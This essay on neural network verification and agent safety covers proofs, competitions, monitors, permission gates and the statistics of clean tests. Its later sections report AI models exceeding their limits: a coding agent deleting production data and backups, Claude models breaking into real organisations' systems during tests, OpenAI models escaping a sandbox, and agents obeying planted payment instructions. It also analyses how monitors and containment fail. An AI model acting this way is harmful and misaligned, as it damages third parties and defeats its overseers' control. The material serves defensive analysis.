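A single pass through an ordinary neural network always ends, so a proof about it needs no invariant over endless steps. Such a proof usually shows that no input in a given region produces an output in a forbidden region. For an image classifier, the input region might be every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel, and the forbidden outputs are the wrong labels.

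Many networks are built from units that compute relu(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny network with two of them:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

The claim is that y never exceeds 1.5. The cheapest way to check it is to follow the calculation from input to output and keep only the smallest and largest value that each quantity could have:

- x lies between −1 and 1, and so does −x.
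- relu(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does relu(−x).
- y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

Each line is correct, but the upper bound on y is 2, which is more than 1.5, so the bounds neither prove nor refute the claim. In fact y cannot reach 2, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The interval bounds allow it because they don't record that both units depend on the same x.

Splitting the problem at x = 0 recovers it:

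- If x ≥ 0, then relu(x) = x and relu(−x) = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then relu(x) = 0 and relu(−x) = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Together the two cases prove that y never exceeds 1, so the claim is true.

A unit is uncertain if its input can be either negative or positive within the region. Each uncertain unit has two cases, so k of them can give up to 2ᵏ combinations. The example has two uncertain units, which could give up to four combinations, but x and −x can't both be positive, so two cases were enough. A network with 300 uncertain units could have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

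Verifiers, the programs that carry out these proofs, try to avoid most of the splitting by using better bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe CROWN, a widely used method that bounds each unit by straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

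relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example, this gives relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them cancels the x and leaves y ≤ 1 without any splitting. The interval bounds didn't allow this cancellation because they don't contain x.

Straight lines are still approximations. At x = 0 the bound on y is 1 but the true value is 0, and this slack builds up from layer to layer in a deep network. It builds up much faster with intervals. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some of the intermediate bounds, the final bounds moved by roughly 4 to 6 in a four-layer network and by 750 or more in a six-layer one. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this kind "can make stupid mistakes" because of such overestimates, but adds that they work well in practice.

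A bound that is too loose makes the verifier return "unknown" for a safe network, but never "proved" for an unsafe one, as long as the verifier has no bugs. When the result is "unknown", a complete verifier splits the region and computes new bounds for each piece until it has an answer or runs out of time.

### Reluplex and aircraft collisions

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a verifier that extended a standard algorithm for linear constraints to networks of ReLU units. It split a unit into its two cases only when it had to. They tried it on networks developed for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. One property they checked was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

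These networks are now a standard test for newer tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 45 of them. Each has 300 units in six layers, with five inputs for the state of the aircraft and five outputs for the possible advice. The test has 186 problems, which come from checking ten properties, some on all 45 networks and some on only one. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

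A system with five inputs, each with a known physical range, is close to the easiest case for proving that a system never does something. The input region covers every encounter of a certain kind, and aviation engineers can say in advance which advice would be wrong.

### Two years of the verification competition

The annual competition gives the clearest picture of what verifiers can do. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, an input region and a forbidden output region. Before time runs out, a tool has to prove that no input in the region produces a forbidden output, or find one that does. The 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN won in both years. The table covers the main track and uses the stricter of the two scoring rules that the organisers tried in 2025.

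| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools ranked | 7 | 13 |
| Instances that the winner solved | 2,575 | 3,164 of 3,373 |
| Of these, claims proved | 1,493 | 1,982 |
| Of these, counterexamples found | 1,082 | 1,182 |
| Wrong answers from the winner | 0 | 1 |
| Most wrong answers from any tool | 55 | 955 |

Solving 94% of the instances is impressive, but the tools' own teams propose many of the benchmarks, and the set of problems changes from year to year. A 2026 benchmark shows some of the remaining difficulty. It uses six image classifiers trained with the aim of making them easy to verify, yet α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks when given 1,000 seconds for each. One classifier labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, but the proofs covered only 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255.

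The 955 wrong answers in 2026 came from Agate, an early version of a new tool. The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples, and Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94 wrong answers, and nnenum had 58.

In 2025, SobolBox gave the largest number of wrong answers. It samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and reports a claim as proved if the extremes it finds stay within the limits. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound", which also fairly describes any argument based on a search that found no violation.

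In the competition, a tool that reports a violation has to supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input to check. A tool that reports a proof doesn't have to supply the proof. Its answer counts as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so false proofs can be counted as correct in the tables. The organisers try to catch more of them by including networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

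The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, is a verifier that two Stony Brook University researchers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved 3,108 instances, and the organisers list no wrong answers for it.

### The distance to frontier models

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, VGG-16, is an image classifier designed in 2014 and accounted for only 18 of the instances. The largest language models with published weights have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

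The comparison is worse for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The competition's vision transformer benchmark used two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The team that proposed it used fewer layers and changed part of the design because transformers are so hard to verify. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) describes transformers as "largely out of reach" for verification tools.

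Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's test on a network with a single very wide hidden layer needed almost 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor, although the layer's weights took up only about 4 gigabytes. Splitting the work across two processors halved the memory needed on each, but a network with a trillion parameters would require far more memory.

The mathematics of transformers is another difficulty. A transformer contains attention heads, components that set how much each piece of text, or token, draws on the others. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) computed bounds for every head of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, one head at a time. His bounds were tighter than CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. He attributes the difficulty to the step where a head multiplies one token's numbers by another's. If both sets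 of numbers can vary freely within given ranges, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard with as few as two tokens. It becomes easy if the token that draws on the others is fixed, or if the tokens can change only to alternatives on a list.

That last result is encouraging, because real text comes from a finite list of tokens. But Ataei's bounds are for single heads, and GPT-2 small has 144 of them along with many other components. He also points out that when loose bounds produce a weak certificate, nobody can tell whether the model is fragile or the method is poor. A failed proof, like a failed search for a counterexample, leaves the question open.

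The size of the input region matters at least as much as the size of the network. Many competition problems cover only tiny changes to one image. The company with the coding agent needs a claim about every request, file and error message that the agent might read, and these don't all fit in a small region around one example.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most proofs about networks treat them as functions of real numbers, but computers round nearly every result. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use:

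softsign(x) = x / (|x| + 1).

A short, valid proof shows that this function never decreases as x increases over the real numbers, but a program that computes it in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can return a smaller value for a larger x. At x = 15 the program returns 0.9375, and at about 15.000003 it returns roughly 0.93749994.

Each rounding error is tiny, but large networks perform billions of operations that can introduce one. Rounding also makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, which can vary between machines. Manino and colleagues cite work showing that the resulting discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs verifiers produce.

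In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a claim on one kind of hardware but not on another, so whether the same network was safe depended on where it ran. When the organisers accepted violations within a tolerance of one millionth, SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437. In 2026 the organisers checked every counterexample with a fixed version of the software. Counterexamples that met the output condition only to within 1/10,000 still earned points, but couldn't be used to overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that no rule of this kind settles the borderline cases for every machine.

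One response is to verify the program that actually runs, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest of which were whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest. Another response is to widen the bounds enough to absorb the rounding, as the verifier PyRAT does on ordinary processors. This works if the original proof has some margin. In the worked example, y stays below 1 and the limit is 1.5, so a rounding error in the seventh decimal place cannot push y past the limit.

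### How hard exact checking is

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether any input in the region gives a forbidden output is NP-complete. When the answer to a problem in the class NP is "yes", there is short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is the bad input, and checking it means running the network once. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in NP, so a method that solved it quickly for every network would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

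Every unsafe network has a short proof that it is unsafe, but nobody knows whether every safe network has a short proof that it is safe. Most complexity theorists expect that some safe networks don't.

Until recently, people often went further and said that exact checking must take exponential time in the worst case. That claim relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the logic problem Katz and colleagues used in their proof, can't be solved any faster. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so the argument no longer works. Today's verifiers are no faster as a result, and an algorithm that takes less than exponential time can still be too slow to be practical.

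The problem is harder for agents because they run their models many times. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied small ReLU networks that receive their own output as the next input. Bergsträßer and colleagues studied a simplified transformer in which each position draws on exactly one other position, and asked whether there is any text, of any length, that it accepts. "Accepts" could stand for any reaction to the text, such as issuing a delete command.

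| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can a relu network, run once, give a forbidden output? | NP-complete |
| Can it do so within T runs, with T written as T tally marks? | NP-complete |
| Can it do so within T runs, with T written in binary digits? | NEXP-complete |
| Can it do so after any number of runs? | Undecidable |
| Does the simplified transformer accept any text? | EXPSPACE-complete |

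How T is written matters because difficulty is measured against the length of the question. A limit of a billion runs can be written in thirty binary digits, so a short question can be about a very long process. Problems that are NEXP-complete or EXPSPACE-complete provably have no method that is fast in every case, whatever the answer to P versus NP. Bournez and colleagues proved their results for networks with no more than four units in any layer, so making the network narrow doesn't avoid this difficulty.

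The transformer result arises because a transformer can count extremely high for its size, as Bergsträßer and colleagues showed. For each n, they built one whose size grows only moderately with n but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols, which is more than 10³⁸ for n = 7. A test could run for the lifetime of the universe without reaching the first text that triggers the behaviour.

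No real agent will read a text of that length either. A model with a fixed input limit can't receive the trigger, so this example is little evidence of whether a deployed model is safe. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformer that can't build such counters and may be easier to verify. All the results in the table are about the hardest cases, and the competition shows that tools solve many practical ones.

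### Harm is not a region of outputs

Even with a perfect verifier, someone has to specify which outputs to forbid. This is easy for ACAS Xu, because there are five pieces of advice and engineers know which one is wrong. It is harder for a coding agent, because whether a command does harm depends on the system it runs on. The same command to delete a table is routine in a test environment and a disaster in production. The agent in the July 2026 incident confused the two environments. A list of forbidden commands would have had to either allow the disaster or block ordinary work.

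One competition benchmark was designed to verify that a chatbot recognises when someone asks whether it is a robot. Its designers generated variations of sentences with the same meaning and used a language model to convert each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew a box around the numbers for each original sentence and its variations. The task for verifiers is to prove that a small network, with about 4,000 parameters, classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside every box.

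Großmann separates three difficulties in specifying what an AI system should do. People have to agree on what they want and find out what an action will lead to, and the answers may change over time. His example of the second is an AI that helps a pharmaceutical company improve how two proteins bind. The work may be harmless given everything known today, but become dangerous if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar binding. Inspecting the AI's output would not reveal this danger, because it depends on a fact about the pathogen. Judging effects requires a world model, a description of how actions change the world.

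This is a serious objection to proving that an AI system "does no harm". It has less force against narrow claims such as "no row disappears from this database", which can be defined without a theory of human values. But the narrow claim does not cover any other way the agent could hurt the company.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to build the missing pieces. Their framework has three components:

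- a world model that describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain;
- a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

The strongest argument for this approach is that nobody has to verify a trillion-parameter model. A powerful but untrusted AI can design a plan or a small control program and write a proof that it is safe. Because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, a simple checker can then examine the proof and reject it if any step is wrong. It doesn't matter how the AI found the proof or what it was trying to achieve.

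A proof of this kind also requires its assumptions to be written down. If a developer reports that an agent passed 10,000 tests, an outsider can dispute little except the choice of tests. With a written world model, an outsider can go through it line by line and look for what is missing.

Progress on the three components has been uneven. AI has become very good at writing proofs, as the 17 million machine-checked lines for the Riemann hypothesis show, and Vibecheck suggests that it can write good verifiers too. But world models that are both detailed and trustworthy are still rare outside engineering. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

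Two benchmarks from the 2026 competition give an idea of what is possible now. One covers nine control tasks, each with two to six state variables. In each task, a network of at most about 4,000 parameters defines a set of safe states, and the verifier has to prove that no state in the set breaks the safety rule and that one step from any of them leads to a state in the set. This is the invariant method again, with the network supplying the invariant and equations for the controlled system serving as the world model. In the other, the verifier has to prove that a controller keeps a small drone stable. The world model there is a neural network trained to approximate how the drone moves, so the proof is about the approximation.

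In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued against the approach, mainly on the grounds that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world. Defenders of the framework agree that the guarantee depends on the world model, just as seL4's depends on the hardware. They propose using cautious models that allow for anything not known to be impossible, and switching to a safe fallback when observations stop matching the model. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the guarantee weaker than the word suggests. The fallback also helps only if the system detects the mismatch before the damage is done.

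Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats people worry about most. For example, predicting what a new molecule does in a human body is far beyond current simulations. The usual reply is to prove something that doesn't require the prediction. A DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it makes only sequences on an approved list, so nobody would need to model what the others would do. This works, but it restricts the machine to what people already understand. For an AI meant to discover new drugs, that may rule out most of its value.

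A related difficulty is that even a perfect model needs data about the current state of the world, which Dickson doubts people can measure precisely enough. A verifier can work with ranges instead of exact values, as in the example with x between −1 and 1, but wide ranges give loose bounds, which may not rule out the forbidden behavior.

Finally, Dickson expected AI to be of little help with all this until it was already dangerous. Since 2024, AI has helped more with writing proofs than he expected. He may still be right about the rest, since a better theorem prover doesn't measure anything or reveal what a world model has left out.

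The case for the framework is therefore much stronger for some claims than for others. The rules by which a database server accepts or rejects commands are themselves software, so a model of them can be exact, unlike a model of the human body. But the model still has to include everything that matters. At PocketOS, a single call to the cloud provider deleted both the database and its backups. If a world model had treated the backups as separate, a verifier could have produced a valid proof that the company would never lose its data.

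## Removing the means instead of predicting the agent

A company that can't prove what its coding agent will do can still limit what the agent is able to do. For example, it can give the agent a database account that can read and add rows but not delete them. The server then rejects every delete command from that account, whether the agent sent it because of a misreading, an instruction planted by an attacker or an unlucky random choice. To rely on this, the company has to understand how the server handles permissions, but not how the model works.

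When the company can remove the means to act, it is easier to guarantee that the agent won't do something than that it will. The company can supply every tool and credential needed to copy the customer records to a new table, and the agent may still make a mistake or give up. Taking an ability away only removes some of the possible runs, so if the agent deleted nothing in any run before, it deletes nothing in the runs that remain. A guarantee of success may no longer hold, because the removed runs may be the ones in which the agent would have succeeded.

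The undecidability results don't rule out using a monitor. They apply to classifying a program as it is, whereas a monitor, as Pérez-Acle points out, changes what the program does.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can't see the future, and it can't see what the program would have done in other runs. Any rule it enforces therefore has to meet three conditions:

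1. The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
2. If a partial run τ breaks the rule, so does τ followed by any continuation. The program might stop right after τ, so the monitor can't let τ through in the hope that later steps will put things right.
3. Every run that breaks the rule has already broken it after some finite number of steps. Otherwise the monitor would never have a reason to step in.

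Rules that meet all three are safety properties, so a monitor of this kind can enforce nothing else. The converse fails, because some safety properties are beyond it too. For the database agent, the results look like this:

| Rule | Safety property? | Can a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never drop a table | Yes | Yes |
| Never drop the old table before the copy is complete | Yes | Yes |
| Eventually complete the copy | No | No |
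| Complete the copy within ten minutes | Yes | No |
| Complete the copy within 10,000 steps | Yes | Yes, by stopping the agent early |
| Never reveal a customer's details through the output | No | Only by enforcing a stricter rule |

The monitor can't enforce the deadline in the fourth row, even though a deadline turns a duty into a safety property. The deadline only makes failure visible. If the monitor stops the agent, the ten minutes still run out. If the limit counts the agent's own steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the agent at step 9,999. This keeps the agent from breaking the rule but leaves the copy unfinished.

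Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except deliver the service, but it can't prevent the seller from doing nothing.

The company can enforce part of a duty, as in the second row, where the agent can't get rid of the old table without finishing the copy first. It can also give the duty to something else, such as an ordinary scheduled program that makes the nightly backup. The backup may then be very reliable, but the guarantee is about the program rather than the agent.

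The last row shows that the advantage doesn't extend to every prohibition. Whether an output gives away a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret were different. No single run contains that information, so a monitor has to enforce a cruder rule, such as "send no messages after reading a file". This monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and then blocks every message, including harmless ones.

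Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extended Schneider's analysis to agents that call tools. Ray's gate sits between the agent and the tools and decides on each action before it takes effect. It must let through nothing that breaks the rule, and it must never interfere with a run that complies. Ray proved that, for any rule that at least one run could satisfy, a gate can do both exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can tell from the actions so far whether the rule still holds.

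The rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails this test. The gate can't reverse a completed payment, and blocking the payment would also disrupt runs in which a confirmation would have followed. A system could enforce the rule if it could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived. Similarly, a company can mark rows as deleted and erase them only after an administrator has confirmed the backup.

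Ray's theorem assumes that the gate has correct answers to the questions its rules depend on. That is reasonable for the amount of a payment, but less reasonable for a rule against emailing personal data to strangers, because something has to judge whether a text contains personal data, and its judgments will sometimes be wrong. For a single decision of this kind, catching more violations generally means blocking more harmless actions. Ray shows that rearranging the same information cannot improve on the best available trade-off.

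### From credentials to proofs

Withholding credentials is the simplest mechanism and the coarsest. An agent whose job includes clearing out expired login sessions, for example, needs permission to delete from the sessions table, and an ordinary database permission would also let it delete live sessions.

A gate with written rules can be more selective. It might allow deletions from the sessions table only, up to 1,000 rows a day, and only after a backup. But the company must then rely on Schneider's assumptions that the gate can stop the agent and detect every step that matters, and that the agent cannot change the gate's rules or its record of past steps.

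The company can also check a whole script before running it. Linux does this with eBPF, a system for loading small programs into the kernel, whose verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe. Such a checker doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Pérez-Acle states what it does need: if O is the set of programs it is obliged to admit, P the set of all permitted programs and A the set it actually admits, then

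O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

For the database, O might be the few dozen kinds of report and import that the company needs every week. A checker that accepts only scripts built from approved templates is sufficient if the templates cover those tasks and cannot delete anything. It will reject some safe scripts, which is allowed.

In the last variant, proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that it obeys the rule, and the receiving machine checks the proof before running the program. George Necula introduced the method in 1997. Whoever wrote the program must find the proof, though Schneider notes that a compiler can produce it automatically for certain rules. An agent could submit a script with a proof that it never touches the customer table. As with proofs about neural networks, the proof guarantees only what its statement covers. But a fifty-line script is far easier to prove things about than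 the model that wrote it.

### What the refusals cost

All of these mechanisms block some harmless actions. Pérez-Acle measured this for about the crudest list possible, which admits a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. He applied it to every machine of a simple type with three, four and five states, including more than five million with five states. The list never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9% at three states to 47.3% at five. For the "never leak" rule, the corresponding list bans all publishing, and the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 35.3% to 10.9%.

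These figures result from a crude list, not from undecidability, since machines this small can all be classified exactly. Better checkers refuse far less. On all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, methods that give a verdict only when they have finite evidence for it settled 98.2% of the safety cases without an error. The figures are a poor guide to what a company would lose with an agent, whose scripts are longer and written for a purpose. Still, the fall from three states to five is a warning, because a longer script is more likely to contain a delete command somewhere, even one that would never run.

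Schneider describes the extreme case, a rule that forbids every run. Such a rule enforces any prohibition but makes the agent useless.

### Turning written policies into rules

Companies mostly write their policies in ordinary prose, and much of the 2026 work on agents tries to turn them into rules a machine can apply.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to translate a policy into Cedar, Amazon Web Services' open-source language for access rules. Software then checks the draft for syntax errors, contradictions and mismatches with the agent's tools, and a second language model assesses whether the rules preserve the policy's meaning. The engine therefore applies the rules mechanically as written, but the guarantee that they match the policy depends on a model's assessment.

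Mondl and colleagues tested the Cedar rules on recorded runs of agents that work with medical records. The agents' policy had 88 rules, 23 of which earlier researchers had coded by hand. In the setting without typed tools or other guardrails, the Cedar rules blocked all 89 runs that tried to change a record, but a single rule against all changes would have scored the same. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. Because the runs were recorded, the agent couldn't respond to a refusal by going back and asking. Mondl and colleagues say they measured coverage, not usefulness. They also report from their field tests that overly narrow rules lead developers to switch the protection off.

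*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) examines errors in translating policies into rules. In one draft, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login, so the agent could never have done anything. The paper's compiler looks for such defects without a language model. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline's policy and 13% of those for a shop's.

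With the surviving rules in force, the share of the airline agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent also made fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, but completed its tasks more consistently. On banking tasks, success on ordinary work fell from 79.2% to 70.8% with the gate, though with only 16 tasks this could be chance.

Cedar doesn't record earlier steps, so a rule about the order of actions needs another component to do so. *Tether* (2026) describes a verified engine that keeps this record. One of its example rules forbids uploading a file that was copied from any server on a list and has not been rewritten since. An administrator can express this rule directly if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files. But coding agents usually have a general command shell, in which case the engine receives each action as a string of text and the rule can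 only approximate what the administrator intended.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim. Its system translates each proposed action into logical constraints, and a solver checks these against a fixed set of safety rules before the action is carried out. The paper treats the model as an adversary that knows all the rules. The proof also assumes that no action reaches the outside world without passing this check, and that the agent can't alter the solver, the rules or the translation. Under these assumptions, the agent can't reach a forbidden state, however clever the model is.

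In two test scenarios, one with money transfers and one with company data, no attack succeeded and the system blocked nothing legitimate. The core check took 0.44 milliseconds on average, which is good evidence that the approach is fast enough to use. The results are hardly evidence for the assumptions, because the experimenters built the test so that the assumptions held.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of such methods. On one benchmark, language models translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions correctly into a formal planning language. That language isn't Cedar, but the result is a reason to check a model's translations. They consider monitoring during a run the most mature approach, but its guarantees covered only single actions or short sequences, never a whole task.

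One study in the review is directly relevant to the claim that nothing can force an agent to succeed. Its monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The airline result in *NOMOS* went in the opposite direction, so a gate doesn't always have this effect. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty.

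### Other routes and permitted actions

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and Deng, 2026), a specification written at a Chinese security company, is unusually explicit about what an "allow" or "block" from a correct gate doesn't establish. Its list includes whether the stated intention was the right one, whether the evidence was true, whether every action passes through the gate, and whether the outcome is correct.

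A gate works only if every action passes through it, which is itself a universal claim. Schneider recognized this problem with his rule about messages. A system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule holds only if its author has found them all. The PocketOS deletion went through the cloud provider, so a gate that checked only the commands sent to the database server would not have checked it.

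Still, the company is better off. It no longer has to support a claim about everything a model might do, only one about accounts, keys and network connections, which it can list and check one at a time. The list will be shorter if the agent has a few specific tools than if it has a shell and unrestricted network access.

An agent can cause a forbidden outcome using only permitted actions. A database account that can't delete rows may be able to update them, and an agent that overwrites every customer's name and address with blanks has destroyed the data without deleting a row. In the banking tests, Yu and colleagues found that their gate stopped every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 cases the agent followed the attacker's planted instruction and sent the money to someone the customer had paid before. The gate applied its policy correctly, since the policy allowed payments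 to known recipients. Even when a company defines a prohibition by its effect, it has to work out which permitted actions can produce that effect, and this takes knowledge of the system that no rule engine supplies.

### Tests that were not sealed off

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Irregular, an outside partner, built the tests with fictional targets. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

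In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January, which the first search of about 141,000 runs had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. In one of the four incidents, a model mistook a real company for the fictional target with a similar name and deleted some of the company's records.

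The four incidents came from only seven runs. In the other runs, the false assumption of isolation did no comparable damage, so the record looked much as it would have if the isolation had been real. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. That is probably right, and it supports removing the means, but the incidents also show the weakness of relying on that method alone. Once the barrier was missing, the only protection left was the model's own conduct, because these tests deliberately ran without the safeguards that Anthropic's released models carry. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but another carried on after recognising that its target was a real company.

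In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, to monitor runs as they happen, and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims of inability, such as "You do not have internet access". If a claim of inability turns out to be false, it gives the model no guidance about what to do.

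A configuration check would have caught the open connection, but it would not have helped in the case that prompted Anthropic's review. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that tighter isolation helps, but that it is hard to build a box that will hold something much smarter than its builders.

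This objection is stronger against some barriers than others. A company can list its network connections and try each one before a run, but it can't list the undiscovered flaws in the software that enforces the barrier. A proof about that software, like the one for the seL4 kernel, can rule out whole classes of flaws, as long as its assumptions hold, including those about the hardware.

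## How much a series of clean tests shows

When an agent needs permission to delete some of the data, the company can't rely on permissions alone. It can also test the agent on thousands of realistic tasks and count how often it deletes something it shouldn't. A series of tests in which this never happens is called a null result, and it limits how often the agent could plausibly be deleting the wrong data.

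### The rule of three

Suppose the agent wrongly deletes production data in a fraction p of its runs, and no run influences another. Each run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that a clean series leaves plausible is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

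p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if n tests produce no failures, 3/n is an upper confidence bound on the probability of failure per test. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with a new procedure.

After 3,000 clean runs, the bound for the database agent is 1 in 1,000. If a vendor's customers then run the agent a million times a day, up to 1,000 deletions a day would be consistent with the tests. The company's claim about the next six months requires a bound of 1 in 10 million, which takes about 30 million clean runs. At 10,000 runs a day, that testing would take more than eight years.

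The bound is only an upper limit on the agent's deletion rate. The true rate may be far below 1 in 1,000, or zero, and a clean series can't distinguish between these. Plain sampling has the same problem with most well-trained models, which is why *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers the model towards harmful outputs instead. 95% confidence means that an agent with a rate of 1 in 1,000 or more would get through 3,000 runs without a deletion at most about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent is safe. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6. This all assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the testers notice every deletion.

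How much a series of clean tests shows also depends on what the company does after a failure. Suppose it adjusts the agent's instructions, restarts the count, and releases the agent once it has 3,000 clean runs in a row. If the adjustments make no difference, an agent that deletes data in 1 run in 1,000 will still pass eventually, after about 19,000 runs on average. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a more cautious rule from 1997, under which the assessor keeps the failure in the count and assumes that the repair changed nothing. In one example, an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate needs 4,602 clean uses to be 99% sure that the next 46 will succeed. With one failure, the total rises to 9,229.

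### How far a clean result should move belief

To decide how much more to trust the agent after the tests, the company needs the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test result if the agent is unsafe divided by its probability if the agent is safe. The company multiplies its earlier odds that the agent is unsafe by this ratio to get the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 almost rules out that the agent is unsafe.

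Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for AI models that answer harmful requests. An unsafe model gives harmful answers at a rate pᵤ and a safe one at a lower rate pₛ, which Kaur mostly sets at half of pᵤ. For n clean answers, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₀ = ((1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ))ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000, 520 clean answers give a ratio of 0.77, which lowers a 50% probability that the model is unsafe to about 44%. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to about 7%. The second drop is larger because a model with a rate of 1 in 100 would give about five harmful answers on average and would rarely give none, while a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would give none 59% of the time.

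Kaur calculated how many independent clean tests different conclusions require:

| Conclusion | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds that the model is unsafe fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
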